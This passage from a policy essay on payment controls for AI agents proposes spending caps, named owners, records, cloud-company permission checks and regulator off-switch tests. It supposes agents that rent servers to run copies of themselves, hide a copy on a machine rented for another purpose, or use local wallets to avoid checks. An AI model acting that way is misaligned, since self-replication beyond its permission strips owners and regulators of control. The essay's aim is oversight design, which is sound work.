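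This loss of privacy may bother people more than the ten minutes. A person whose agent bought medical information for a few cents at a time would leave a list of her health worries under her own name. The safe harbour doesn't require her to send that list to anyone. She or her wallet company could keep it, and an investigator could get it with a warrant.

Payment companies could remove most of the paperwork by making the conditions their default settings. A bank's app might propose a cap based on last month's spending and let the owner renew it with one tap. But that would make it easier to approve without reading, which is already a weakness of human approval. A careless renewal does little harm when a shop buys crisps from the same wholesaler every week, but when the money is for servers that run copies of the agent, the app should make the owner type in the cap.

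The conditions would also save some users money. Mills argues that a firm will require a person to confirm every step if it can't tell who would bear a loss. A named person, a cap and a record would give the firm less reason to require this.

### Who could check

Banks and wallet companies already verify customers and reject payments, so they are well placed to check the named person, the cap and the expiry date. Authorisation is harder for them to check. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials also raised this problem on 16 November, in comments about how to find out whether a customer's agent has authority to move money and how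 to keep institutions accountable for the agents they deploy.

Cloud companies are best placed to check for copies, since a copy has to run somewhere. Pinsent Masons suggests that retailers might have to verify an agent's authority before completing a sale, and a cloud company could do the same before renting out a machine, without having to read everything on its customers' servers. The company would refuse if the agent's permission didn't cover servers, and would rent it only one machine if the permission covered one copy. This wouldn't catch an agent that rented a server for the shop's website and then installed a copy of itself there, but it would give the company grounds to close the account when it found out.

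A regulator could test off-switches directly. An inspector might choose a hundred operators at random, ask each to stop an agent while they watch, then check the wallet and confirm with the cloud company that nothing is still running. The test takes minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's account of what the agent intended, but the regulator needs the right powers. The FCA supervises financial firms and the CMA enforces consumer law, so a snack shop whose agent quietly filled rented servers might be nobody's responsibility.

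If nearly all honest agents carried a verifiable permission, a missing permission would also be a useful warning sign. It isn't one yet, because researchers who looked for a complete public deployment of AP2 in 2026 found none.

All these checks depend on a company that sits between the agent and the resources it tries to acquire. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer and holds the key to its own wallet can buy from any seller that accepts stablecoins and doesn't ask to see a permission. Its owner could voluntarily meet all six conditions, but if she didn't, the first outsider able to notice might be the company that rented the agent its second machine.
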